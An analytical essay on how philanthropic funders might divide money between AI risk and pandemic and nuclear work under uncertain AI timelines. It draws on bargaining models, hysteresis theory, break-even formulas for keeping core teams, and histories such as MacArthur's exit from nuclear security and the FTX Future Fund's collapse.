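Under the philosopher Harry Lloyd's simpler property-rights approach, each theory owns a share of the resources in proportion to credence, and its representative may spend, lend or trade that share. In the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor called J is torn between a theory that favours global health charities, in which she has 60% credence, and one that favours charities for future generations. One initially plausible proposal is that she gives 60% of her donations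 to global health charities. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), Plant explores a similar arrangement, in which representatives get resources in proportion to credence and then bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that real philanthropists already use something like proportional splitting.

Lloyd defends the approach, but he finds proportional splitting much more convincing for moral uncertainty than for uncertainty about facts, and argues that a response that is irrational for one may be rational for the other. This is a reason for caution in applying it to AI timelines, which are a factual question.

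The table compares the methods for a funder who gives early AI a 70% chance and thinks AI work has three times the leverage if AI comes early.

| Method | Share for AI risk |
|---|---|
| Single calculation, constant returns | 100% |
| Single calculation, logarithmic returns | 87.5% |
| Nash bargaining, constant returns | 70% |
| Parliament, if the delegates make no deal | 70% chance of everything, 30% chance of nothing |
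| Property rights, before any trade | 70% |

Rethink Priorities has built an online Moral Parliament Tool for comparing such methods. A user sets how much weight each worldview gets and how well each project does by that worldview's standards, then sees how the budget changes under different rules, including Nash bargaining and expected value. This can show a funder how much the choice of rule matters. The tool's worldviews are moral ones, so a user would have to adapt it to compare views about AI timelines.

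### Sempere's objection and a trade that answers it

Fixed budgets can waste money even by the funder's own standards. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a funder with two causes, green and red, and a fixed yearly budget for each. In the first year, the funder buys 10 units of green with money that could have bought 2 units of red, so a unit of green must be worth at least 0.2 units of red to the funder. The funder also buys 3 units of red with money that could have bought 5 units of green, so a unit of green must be worth at most 0.6 units of red. The next year, green has worse projects and red has better ones, but the budgets stay the same, so the funder's choices imply a different exchange rate. The funder could have had more of both by moving money to green in the first year and to red in the second.

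Trade between budgets can fix this. Suppose the managers of a short-timeline budget and a long-timeline budget each have a fixed sum for 2027 and 2028. The table gives invented figures for how much good another $1 million would do in each budget, by its manager's standards.

| Year | Short-timeline budget | Long-timeline budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | 2 |
| 2028 | 3 | 4 |

The long-timeline manager gives the short-timeline manager $2 million in 2027 and gets it back in 2028. The short-timeline budget gains 10 units from the first transfer and loses 6 from the second, while the long-timeline budget loses 4 and then gains 8. Both end up 4 units ahead, without anyone having to decide how many units of one are worth a unit of the other.

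The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in reply to Sempere that one worldview with a fixed yearly budget has the same problem and can solve it by saving or borrowing. In the example, the long-timeline manager could save $2 million until 2028, and the short-timeline manager could borrow $2 million against next year's money. The result would be the same as with a trade, except that trading avoids the cost of an outside loan.

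Longer loans are more dangerous. Suppose the short-timeline manager sees an 80% chance that AI will make any money left in 2032 worthless, while the long-timeline manager sees a 20% chance. If the long-timeline manager lends the other $10 million now in return for $20 million in 2032, both expect to gain, because the borrower values the repayment at $4 million and the lender values it at $16 million. But a funder who owns both budgets and puts the chance at 50% values the repayment at $10 million, so the loan gains them nothing. Unlike the two-year swap, which makes better use of known opportunities, this loan looks profitable only because the managers disagree.

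Repayment is also a problem. Ngo worried that people running an AI-risk budget might become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from other budgets, promising to repay when they feel calmer. The other budgets exist partly in case the AI worldview is completely wrong, so nobody should assume that the alarm is as likely to fall as to rise. Ngo suggested asking supporters of the AI worldview to predict in advance what would make them more or less alarmed. A lender could include such a prediction in the deal, making repayment due on a fixed date unless AI has reached a stated milestone.

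Sempere grants that trade fixes the inconsistency but suspects it hides a deeper fault. The exchange rate would depend on how well each side negotiates, and a funder might do better to estimate directly how much each outcome matters. This approach seems right for timelines, where the two sides can share values. It is less helpful to a funder who can't make the estimates, and Sempere concedes that methods for comparing long-term projects are very rudimentary.

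### One budget for all existential risks

A budget for a worldview is different from a budget for a cause. Sempere gives an extreme case in which a fixed animal budget is spent entirely on the last koala on Earth. A commenter, MichaelStJules, replied that funders should define budgets by values rather than causes, so that people who care about both animals and humans could move their money to humans. By the same logic, the manager of a long-timeline budget could spend all of it on AI safety research for the 2040s, which would hedge against late AI but would not prevent a pandemic.

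Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan put AI risk and pandemic preparedness in the same long-termist bucket, where they competed by the same standard, so a mistaken AI forecast could draw money away from pandemic work. Suppose a funder with $100 million gives half to global health and farm animal welfare and half to existential risks, with the second half divided equally between AI and other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. If new forecasts then raise AI's share of the existential-risk money from 50% to 80%, spending on the other existential risks falls from $25 million to $10 million, while global health and farm animal welfare lose nothing.

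A reader of Clatterbuck and her co-author's post on short timelines thought something like this was already happening. The reader's impression was that funders were maintaining their support for global poverty and animal welfare while funding for non-AI existential risks had fallen dramatically. Rethink Priorities deferred to the reader on the facts, but agreed that if funders support AI and other existential risks from one fixed budget, each extra dollar for one has to come from the other.

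The funder could set a minimum for spending on non-AI risks, or let the whole existential-risk budget grow when AI looks more urgent, as in Karnofsky's deals between worldviews. If that budget grew from $50 million to $65 million, AI work could get $40 million without cuts to pandemic and nuclear work, and the extra $15 million would come from global health and farm animal welfare.

Pandemic and nuclear work could also compete for near-termist money. Karnofsky noted in 2018 that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth funding solely for its benefits to people alive today. Nuclear work looks much stronger by that standard than in a budget that counts only permanent losses.

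## Whether work for long timelines can wait

One objection to hedging now is that work for long timelines can wait. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, only work done before then can help. If it arrives in 2050, people will have more than twenty years to return to pandemics and nuclear weapons. On this view, funders should spend on preparing for early AI now and on everything else later. This is probably the strongest objection to hedging now, because even someone who thinks long timelines are likely and important can make it.

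### Short timelines first, long timelines later

Cotton-Barratt made an early version of the argument in 2015. Many people will be able to work on risks that come late, but only people working today can do anything about risks that come early. Cotton-Barratt thought many of the same considerations would apply to existential risks other than AI.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) puts the point in terms of option value, the benefit of being able to change plans. Someone who prepares for early AI has time to make a new plan if AI turns out to be late, but someone who prepares for late AI and learns in 2028 that it is nearly here does not. Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are a bit stronger overall, and suggests planning around the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

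Delaney makes an exception for plans that need many years of work in sequence, such as building a community, because nobody can rush them at the end. Forethought agrees that not all work for long timelines can be "costlessly deferred". One of its examples is supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may need a decade or more to reach senior ones. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares the problem to that of a town beside a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan immediately, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because there won't be time to build them once an eruption is close.

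It is unclear how much work falls under this exception. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compared work that must be done in sequence to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. But he was less certain of this reason for starting early than of his others, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

The essay also gives a reason to wait that does not depend on AI arriving early. Distant threats are hard to foresee, so research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, when people know which problem to solve. Work that builds up skills, money or supporters could be worth ten times as much if done early, since these can be used on whatever problems turn out to matter. This is a good reason to postpone a study of one particular weapon expected in 2045, but a much weaker reason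 to lose the people who could do it.

Delaney and Forethought were writing about AI safety, where a researcher who switches from preparing for early AI to preparing for late AI stays in the same field. A funder who closes a biosecurity programme and returns in 2032 may find that the field no longer exists. Work on non-AI risks can wait without much loss only if people can restart the field quickly, if its absence does little harm in the meantime, and if they notice in time that AI is late.

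### How quickly a field can restart

Even short gaps in funding can drive people out of research. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied American laboratories whose main grants from the National Institutes of Health came up for renewal. All the grants were eventually renewed, but the money for over a fifth of them came more than 30 days late. In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay of this length made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years.

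Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most, with an increase of 6.1 points, while faculty employment showed no effect. About half of the people pushed out of American employment seem to have left the country, and most published less afterwards. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the funding arrived.

Most people stayed, and delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so these results do not show that a short gap destroys a field. But each of these laboratories lost its funding while others nearby were still hiring. If every funder left a small field at once, its researchers could not find other jobs in it, and the losses could be much larger. The damage to trainees would also take longer to show, because a field can keep its professors even when it has nobody to replace them.

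Some skills are hard to recover from documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted to make the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them. That loss would be welcome, but people who know how to contain an outbreak or inspect a warhead probably have tacit knowledge too, and the world could lose it in the same way.

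### Harm during the gap, and noticing that AI is late

A closed field cannot help if a disaster comes before AI does. If a field's work would have removed a tenth of the danger from engineered pandemics, closing it for five years adds 0.017 percentage points of existential risk at Ord's rate. This is small beside the AI risks discussed earlier, but the true figure may be higher. Forethought thinks pandemics and great-power war may be especially likely in the years just before superintelligence, which are also the years when a funder with short timelines would leave the field closed.

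It may also take a long time to become clear that transformative AI will arrive late. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a funder gives a 30% chance to it arriving in 2040 or later, and spreads the other 70% evenly over the years before. If the only new evidence is that it has not arrived, the probability of a late arrival rises to 41% by the start of 2032 and 65% by the start of 2037. It does not reach 80% until the second half of 2038, so a funder who wants to be that sure must wait until then.

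Better evidence, such as several years without progress despite heavy spending, could settle the matter sooner. But forecasters who expect AI within three years could also keep moving the date back, so that it is always three years away. The funder would do better to set a threshold in advance for reopening the programme, such as a 40% probability of a late world. In this example, the probability would reach 40% around the end of 2031.

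### Dixit's model of entry and exit

A temporary cut can lead to a lasting loss, called hysteresis, even if nobody makes a mistake. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it. The price of its product follows a random walk, so the firm cannot predict whether the price will rise or fall.

Suppose each unit costs $10 to make, and interest comes to $2 a unit on the cost of entry and $1 a unit on the cost of exit. A firm that expected the price never to change would enter at $12 and leave at $9. Dixit shows that when the price is uncertain, the firm should wait for a price above $12 before entering and should leave only at some price below $9. Between these two trigger prices, the firm should stay as it is, whether active or idle. The gap between the triggers is significant even when the costs of entry and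 exit are small.

An active firm may therefore be right to lose money for a while. If it closes and the price recovers, it has to pay the entry cost again, so staying open preserves a valuable option. Dixit (1992) later used this in *Investment and Hysteresis* to explain why real firms stay in business for long periods while operating at a loss.

Dixit was writing about firms, but his argument can be applied to a funder by treating a field's value to the funder as the price. That value falls when forecasts put AI sooner and rises when they put it later. Good forecasts should also change unpredictably, because any foreseeable change should already be in the forecast. If a scare about early AI pushes the value below the exit trigger, the funder closes the field. When the scare passes and the value returns to where it started, it may still be below the entry trigger, in which case the field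 stays closed even though every decision was reasonable.

The comparison gives only limited support to unconditional funding. An exit trigger still applies, so a field whose work has lost nearly all its value should close. A firm can also check the market price every day, whereas a funder has only disputed forecasts.

### When to keep a core team

A funder could cut a field down to a core team, a small group that preserves its skills and could train others if the field expands again. It is worth keeping the core if

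*k* · *T* < *p* · (*R* + *L* · *v*)

Here *k* is the core's yearly cost, *T* is the number of years until the timeline is clear, *p* is the chance of a late world, and *R* is the cost of rebuilding the field from nothing. *L* is the number of years of missing capacity during the rebuilding, and *v* is the loss in each of those years, after subtracting what the field would have cost to run.

In an invented example, a core costs $5 million a year for 5 years, or $25 million in total. If AI turns out to be late, closing the field costs $100 million, made up of $40 million for rebuilding and $60 million for 6 years of missing capacity at $10 million a year. The break-even probability of late AI is therefore 25 / 100 = 25%. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions.

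| Change from the original figures | Break-even chance of a late world |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The core costs $3 million a year | 15% |
| The timeline takes 10 years to become clear | 50% |
| Rebuilding costs $100 million | 16% |
| Rebuilding takes 2 years | 42% |
| Each missing year costs $2 million | 48% |
| Rebuilding costs $5 million and takes 1 year | Never worth keeping |

If Ord's lead times of a couple of years apply to the field, the case for a core is much weaker. If evidence about AI arrives slowly, the core also costs more, but a closed field has longer to decay, which would raise *R* and *L*. The formula leaves out any useful work the core does while it waits. If that work is worth $2 million a year, the net cost falls to $3 million and the break-even probability to 15%.

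So far, a dollar spent on the core has counted the same as a dollar spent later in a late world. But that money could go to AI work instead, which is the strongest argument for doing short-timeline work first. With a 30% chance of a late world, the original core is worth keeping only if a dollar spent on AI today does less than 1.2 times as much good as a dollar spent later in a late world. In the earlier example, AI work did 2.1 units of good on average. At that rate, the funder should close the $5 million team but could justify one costing less than about $2.9 million a year.

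A funder who thinks spending on AI is this valuable can reasonably reject a large hedge and still keep a very small one, provided the smaller team can preserve the same skills. A team below a certain size probably can't. Three people may be enough to maintain policy knowledge but too few to run a high-security laboratory.

### Full funding, a small core or closure

The US Navy faced a choice of this kind in the 2000s, when for the first time it had no new nuclear submarine to design. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) compared keeping more designers than the remaining work required with letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it for the next submarine. Keeping the extra designers was cheaper, and the cheapest plan kept about 800 designers and engineers at one shipyard and 1,050 at the other, including those needed for the remaining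 work.

The Navy could expect to need another submarine, with design work due to start in about 2014, so its *p* was close to 1. A funder who sees a 30% chance of a late world has much less reason to pay for idle capacity. Schank and colleagues also warned that designers need real work to maintain their skills, and that improving existing submarines or designing ones nobody would build might not be enough. A biosecurity team that spent five years waiting for AI forecasts to change would have the same problem.

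If the Navy judged the risks acceptable, they preferred to avoid the gap by starting the next design in 2009 and spreading 15 years of work over 20. This could cost less than keeping spare staff, though the design might be out of date when the first submarine was launched. A funder could similarly stretch a five-year pandemic grant over eight years if the work does not have to finish before AI arrives.

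Suppose the whole field costs $20 million a year, and its work while the timeline is unclear is worth $12 million a year. Full funding then has a net cost of $40 million over five years. Suppose also that keeping a $5 million core would still leave $20 million in rebuilding costs and missing capacity if AI is late, because the core cannot expand instantly. Closing the field would cost $100 million in that case, as before.

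| Chance of a late world | Full funding: expected net cost | Small core | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40m | $27m | $10m |
| 30% | $40m | $31m | $30m |
| 50% | $40m | $35m | $50m |
| 80% | $40m | $41m | $80m |

Closure is cheapest when the chance of a late world is below about 31%, full funding is cheapest when it is above 75%, and a small core is cheapest in between. But if the field's current work is worth $16 million a year, full funding has a net cost of only $20 million and is cheaper than the core at every probability. It is then also cheaper than closure when the chance of a late world is above 20%. A small core therefore makes most sense for a field that would be expensive to rebuild but has little worth doing now. Pandemic work that could stop an outbreak before AI arrives does not fit that description well.

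### Which fields are slow to rebuild

A funder will rarely know *R* and *L* with any precision, but some features suggest that they are high:

- People learn the essential skills by working with someone who already has them, and the training takes years.
- One funder pays for most of the work. In the study by Tham and colleagues, staff in laboratories with several large grants suffered no measurable harm when one was late.
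- Few other employers use the same skills, so people who leave soon get out of practice.
- The work relies on trust between people in rival governments, or on permits and security clearances that take a long time to get.
- The field keeps records that lose value if they stop, such as measurements of which pathogens are circulating. Nobody can go back and collect the missing years.

Buying protective masks has almost none of these features. A funder could stop for five years and then place an order, as long as the factories still existed and no pandemic had come in the meantime. Much desk research is also easy to restart, because a capable newcomer can read the existing reports.

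Even if timelines turn out to be long, the world will still have capable AI, which could make it easier to rebuild a field by teaching newcomers, searching old records and doing some of the research. This might greatly shorten the process when the work is mostly reading and analysis. AI would help less with restoring a trusted channel between American and Chinese weapons scientists, so a small budget for core teams should probably favour people with such relationships over people who write reports.

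## What happened to risk fields that lost their funding

Foundations usually publish where their money went, but they rarely count the people who left the field after the funding ended. The fullest record for an existential-risk field comes from nuclear security, which lost its largest private funder in stages between 2021 and 2024.

### The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation had paid for nuclear work since the 1980s. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million, according to ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), an evaluation the foundation commissioned. The money supported policy research, work with the US Congress, and unofficial talks between experts from rival countries.

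Estimates of the MacArthur Foundation's share of private nuclear funding range from about 30% to 54%. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, quotes the 54% figure, which covers only 2018. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur gave an average of about $15 million a year, or 32% of the $47 million that private donors gave annually. The average is probably the better guide because large multi-year grants make single years misleading.

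MacArthur had hoped for a global agreement by 2030 to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. In 2020 ORS Impact found no clear path to that goal. Grantees had kept communication open between rival governments and had contributed to a few national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. But they had mostly slowed the decline of the wider treaty system. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that governments had been working on these materials since the 1960s and that it could be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough within five or ten years. A slower decline looks like failure if the goal is a treaty, but a funder who mainly wants to prevent a war might value it quite highly.

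MacArthur told grantees in February 2021 that it was leaving the field. It then spent roughly $30 million on a three-year exit programme, made its last payments at the end of 2023, and closed the programme in 2024. Grantees had almost three years' notice, so a field that lost its funding suddenly would probably be harmed more.

MacArthur's exit programme included $12.8 million for ten organisations that the rest of the field relied on. Nearly half found some replacement money, but most still worried that they could not continue as before, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). A couple thought that their organisation or the field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident. MacArthur also spent $5.5 million to bring new people into the field. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined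 were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. This evidence is thin, but it fits Tham and colleagues' finding that funding gaps in laboratories hurt trainees most.

The evaluators held their last interviews in July 2024, about seven months after the final payments, which was too early to see most of the long-term effects. They reported grantees' worries but did not report how many people had left. Toma had predicted with "very high confidence" a massive and potentially irreversible brain drain, but three years after the payments stopped, it is still unclear whether this has happened.

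Women's Action for New Directions shut in 2022 and Global Zero, one of the field's largest groups, collapsed in 2023, according to Cirincione's *Can We Prevent Nuclear Catastrophe during the Trump Administration?*, an essay apparently written in late 2024. Both closed before MacArthur's money had fully run out, and Cirincione blames weak public support and a lack of policy successes as well as lost funding. By contrast, the head of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that it was "very stable" and would adjust.

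A few closures may help a field. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* suggests that losing a major funder can force ineffective organisations to shut. But the loss of funding can also close promising ones. In 2022 Toma had listed Global Zero among the groups that were taking risks, thinking creatively and attracting new talent.

### How much of the money came back

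Toma expected total funding to change little until after 2023 and then to fall by only about $5 million a year. This forecast relied on Longview, which had hired an experienced grantmaker and expected to give around $10 million a year. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 disrupted that plan, and Longview's programme had only about $500,000 for nuclear weapons policy in 2023. Cirincione puts philanthropic grants to the whole field that year at $23 million, about half of Toma's earlier average. The true fall may be smaller, because yearly totals can depend on when a database counts a multi-year grant.

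In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, by then the field's largest private funder, announced a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) names Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens as other backers. At $5.1 million a year, the consortium replaces about a third of MacArthur's annual average. In January 2026 it gave $5.44 million to 12 projects chosen from nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at over $68 million, more than twelve times the amount awarded. The consortium held a second call for proposals in May, with decisions expected in late autumn or winter, according to Global Challenges Foundation's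 *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

The large number of applications suggests that plenty of people still want to do this work. It is weaker evidence that experienced teams have survived, because anyone can apply for a grant. MacArthur's grantees especially valued its multi-year support, which they could spend on whatever their organisation needed. The consortium's first awards, which averaged about $450,000, went instead to specific projects, such as a study of how to verify a ban on nuclear weapons in space. Such grants can restart research within months, but they do less to keep permanent staff together.

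The field has survived a large loss of funders before. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Yet in 2010 arms-control groups ran a campaign for New START that Cirincione considers one of only three successes in nuclear policy this century. So a much smaller field could still do useful work when a political opportunity came. This is only mildly reassuring, because MacArthur kept funding the field through that decline, and its later exit removed the largest funder left.

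Government expertise has shrunk too. In 1997 Congress forced the White House to fold the independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, and in 2005 the Bush administration merged two of the department's arms-control bureaus. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) describes a proposal to merge two more, after layoffs at the Department of Energy. The association depends on private donors and was appealing for money, so it had reason to stress the damage. Still, government cuts leave fewer jobs for experts whose charities have lost funding. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation, so governments may need these experts at short notice.

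### The sudden end of the FTX Future Fund

The collapse of FTX damaged much more than Longview's nuclear plans. The exchange's founders had launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. By the end of June, the fund had committed about $132 million. Its whole team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

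Grantees had no time to prepare, and some had to worry about returning money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruism organisations, later agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its affiliates in 2022. Open Philanthropy offered to consider emergency support for affected projects, but it also temporarily paused most new long-termist commitments and raised its standard for grants.

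The fund had existed for only nine months, so many of the projects it supported were new and had little expertise to lose. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how an established field decays, but better evidence that funders can fail at the same time. Toma's forecast for nuclear work treated Longview's budget as a replacement for MacArthur's, but both disappeared within about a year. If a funder plans to close a programme because another donor will keep the field alive, it should check where that donor's money comes from. Several large donors to existential-risk work now hold wealth tied to AI companies, and a crash in AI shares could cut their giving just as late timelines began to look more likely.

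### Boom and neglect in pandemic preparedness

Governments pay for most pandemic preparedness, and this funding tends to rise after an emergency and then shrink. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001. The next year, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million to prepare for emergencies. By 2019, the same grants had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half their original value after inflation.

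Health departments also lost much of their ordinary funding after the 2008 recession. In 2020 the Associated Press and Kaiser Health News found that at least 38,000 state and local public-health jobs had disappeared since then. This figure is one of the few direct measures of lost capacity in any of these fields, but it does not isolate the effect of cutting preparedness grants because the recession caused much of the loss.

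Ebola started another funding cycle. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money in December 2014, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used part of it to help 49 countries detect and contain outbreaks. By early 2018 the money was running out, and the agency was preparing to scale back its work in 39 of those countries. Congress later provided some more money.

Another American programme, PREDICT, spent ten years and about $200 million looking for animal viruses that might infect people. Its funding ended in September 2019, a few months before doctors identified Covid-19. PREDICT might not have prevented the pandemic even with more funding, since its researchers had worked in China for years without finding the virus that caused it. But a programme that restarts in 2021 cannot collect the samples it missed in 2020.

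The cuts came quickly after Covid-19. In March 2025, less than two years after the United States ended its public-health emergency, the federal health department moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments. Courts blocked some of the cancellations. In April the CDC sent layoff notices to about 2,400 employees and later recalled several hundred of them. In August the government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

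Disease surveillance abroad was also at risk. The World Health Organization warned in March 2025 that its measles and rubella network, with more than 700 laboratories, faced closure because the United States had been its only funder. The network cost about $8 million a year, so a modest donation could have made a large difference.

These figures measure money and jobs, not how much worse the country would now be at containing an outbreak. An epidemiologist who moves from the CDC to a state health department keeps the same skills. If a specialist team breaks up and its members leave public health, the damage may be much greater than the number of jobs lost suggests.

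### What the United States forgot about Fogbank

Lost know-how is easier to see in weapons programmes because engineers can test whether a product works. MacKenzie and Spinardi based their argument about tacit knowledge on designers' recollections and on the history of how nuclear weapons spread. For example, British scientists helped build the first American bombs, yet Britain took more than five years to get from its decision in 1947 to its first test in 1952, compared with about three years for the Americans. Britain also had far less money and material, so tacit knowledge can explain only part of the difference.

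Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched missiles, is a clearer example. The United States stopped making it around the end of the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more to refurbish the warheads in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to do it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that the problems had added $69 million to the programme's cost and delayed it by at least a year.

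Scientists at Los Alamos later explained that the new process cleaned one ingredient more thoroughly than the old one had, which removed an impurity that the material needed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so their successors would still have had trouble even with a complete record of what the makers knew.

The United States did recover the process, however, and a year is a short delay after a gap of well over a decade. It had a rich agency, an urgent need and an exact idea of the product it wanted. A small charity rebuilding a network of arms-control experts would have none of these, and might not learn that something important was missing until a negotiation failed. But research and policy fields are also easier to rebuild in one way, because they seldom depend on one exact recipe. A newcomer can write a good paper on missile defence without copying how people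 did it in 1995, and may write a better one. Fogbank therefore shows that documents can fail to preserve a skill, but its cost and delay are a poor guide to those of rebuilding a policy field.

### Why Covid-19 vaccines came so quickly

Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known example of fast work under pressure. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The US government committed more than $10 billion to developing, manufacturing and buying vaccines, which let companies build production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

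But much of the science was ready. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported in 2005 how to modify mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. In 2017, researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had published a way to hold its spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Oxford's researchers had already tested in people a MERS vaccine that used the same kind of carrier virus as their later Covid-19 vaccine. Money in 2020 could speed up trials and manufacturing, but it could not have produced fifteen years of research in a few months.

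Work can sometimes survive a funding gap if the people stay. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi's group in Texas had developed a vaccine against SARS by 2016, but could not find money for human trials because the disease had disappeared. In 2020 the group adapted its earlier work, which led to Corbevax, a Covid-19 vaccine that India authorised at the end of 2021. The gap delayed the group, but it kept its expertise by running its laboratory on other diseases, which costs less than paying a team to wait.

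Governments can also hire quickly for jobs that need little training. NPR and Johns Hopkins researchers found that the number of contact tracers in the United States rose from about 11,000 in April 2020 to over 50,000 in October. That increase was larger than the 38,000 jobs lost since the recession. By autumn, though, many areas had more cases than their tracers could follow, so even a six-month recovery can be too slow for a disease that spreads in days.

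### Which losses last

Renewed funding quickly restores supplies, basic staffing and individual research projects, as long as experienced people are still around to direct the work. Replacing those people takes much longer. A field that hires no trainees for five years will later have too few mid-career people, and higher salaries can only attract them from elsewhere. The evidence for this is fairly good in laboratories but mostly anecdotal in nuclear policy.

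Gaps in continuous records, such as PREDICT's missing samples, are the losses most certain to be permanent. Institutional memory can also be lost, and as Fogbank shows, the people who hold it may not know which parts matter. Damage to relationships between officials and experts in rival countries is the hardest to measure. A trusted contact probably takes years to replace, but none of these cases shows how many.

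MacArthur's $12.8 million for ten central organisations gives a rough idea of what it costs to preserve a field. It came to about $4.3 million a year, close to the $5 million assumed for a core team in the previous section's example. The organisations also had other donors, so the full cost of keeping them running was higher.

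## Work that pays off whether AI comes early or late

A funder who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive can look for projects that do well on most timelines. It helps to know how long each project takes to have an effect, how much good it does if AI comes early or late, and whether the funder could speed it up or drop it as the evidence changes. A two-year campaign for a mask stockpile and a twenty-year campaign for disarmament might be equally valuable if AI arrives in 2050, but only the mask campaign can finish before 2030.

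A plan that assumes late AI is safer if it can be changed. The student who planned for late AI in the comments on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* would switch to AI safety only if even conservative superforecasters came to expect artificial general intelligence before 2040, or if a national emergency began. Such a trigger is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. In spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP's panel still expected artificial general intelligence in about 2047, and superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts have.

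### Dominance and regret

One project dominates another of the same cost if it does at least as much good on every timeline and more on at least one. A funder can reject a dominated project without knowing anything about AI timelines. But most choices are between projects that are each better on some timeline, as in this table of invented figures.

| Project | AI before 2040 (70%) | AI later or never (30%) | Expected good | Largest regret |
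|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for early AI | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Built for late AI | 1 | 12 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Useful either way | 8 | 9 | 8.3 | 3 |

None of these projects is better than another on both timelines. The project that is useful either way has the highest expected good as long as the chance of late AI is between about 22% and 70%, even though it is not the best on either timeline. Someone who looked only for the best project for each timeline would never choose it.

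The last column measures regret, which is how much more good the best project would have done on the timeline that came true. The minimax regret rule selects the project whose largest regret is smallest. Here it selects the same project as expected value does, but it ignores probabilities. If the chance of late AI fell to 5%, the project built for early AI would do 9.6 units of expected good, compared with about 8 for the project that is useful either way, but the rule would still select the project that is useful either way.

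This is why Ord counts minimising regret as a mistake. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he describes people who avoid projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI suddenly made years of their work obsolete. Even if that happened, the project may have been the best choice when they started it. Minimax regret is easier to defend for someone who can't estimate the probabilities at all. But a funder who puts the chance of late AI anywhere between 25% and 50% knows enough to choose among the three projects in the table.

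### Quick measures and slow ones

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, was the commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* who favoured quick measures. He thought short timelines counted against field-building, major arsenal reductions, and the wide installation of germicidal light and better air filters. He preferred to improve early warning of outbreaks, prepare to expand protection quickly once one begins, reduce the chance that AI systems or tensions over AI start a nuclear war, and help people survive such a war.

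Ord lists kinds of work that can do a great deal of good after five years or more, such as founding research fields and organisations, building movements, writing books, doing foundational research and rising through a government. He considered writing another book, which would keep 80% of its expected value even with a one-in-five chance of coming too late.

The 80% figure is probably too high for a defence whose value builds up year by year. Ord counts the book as fully valuable if it appears in time, but a shelter finished in 2031 does little good if AI transforms the world in 2032. The next table shows how many years a defence would be in use before transformative AI arrived.

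| Defence ready at the start of | AI arrives at the start of 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 7 years | 22 years |
| 2030 | None | 5 years | 20 years |
| 2035 | None | None | 15 years |

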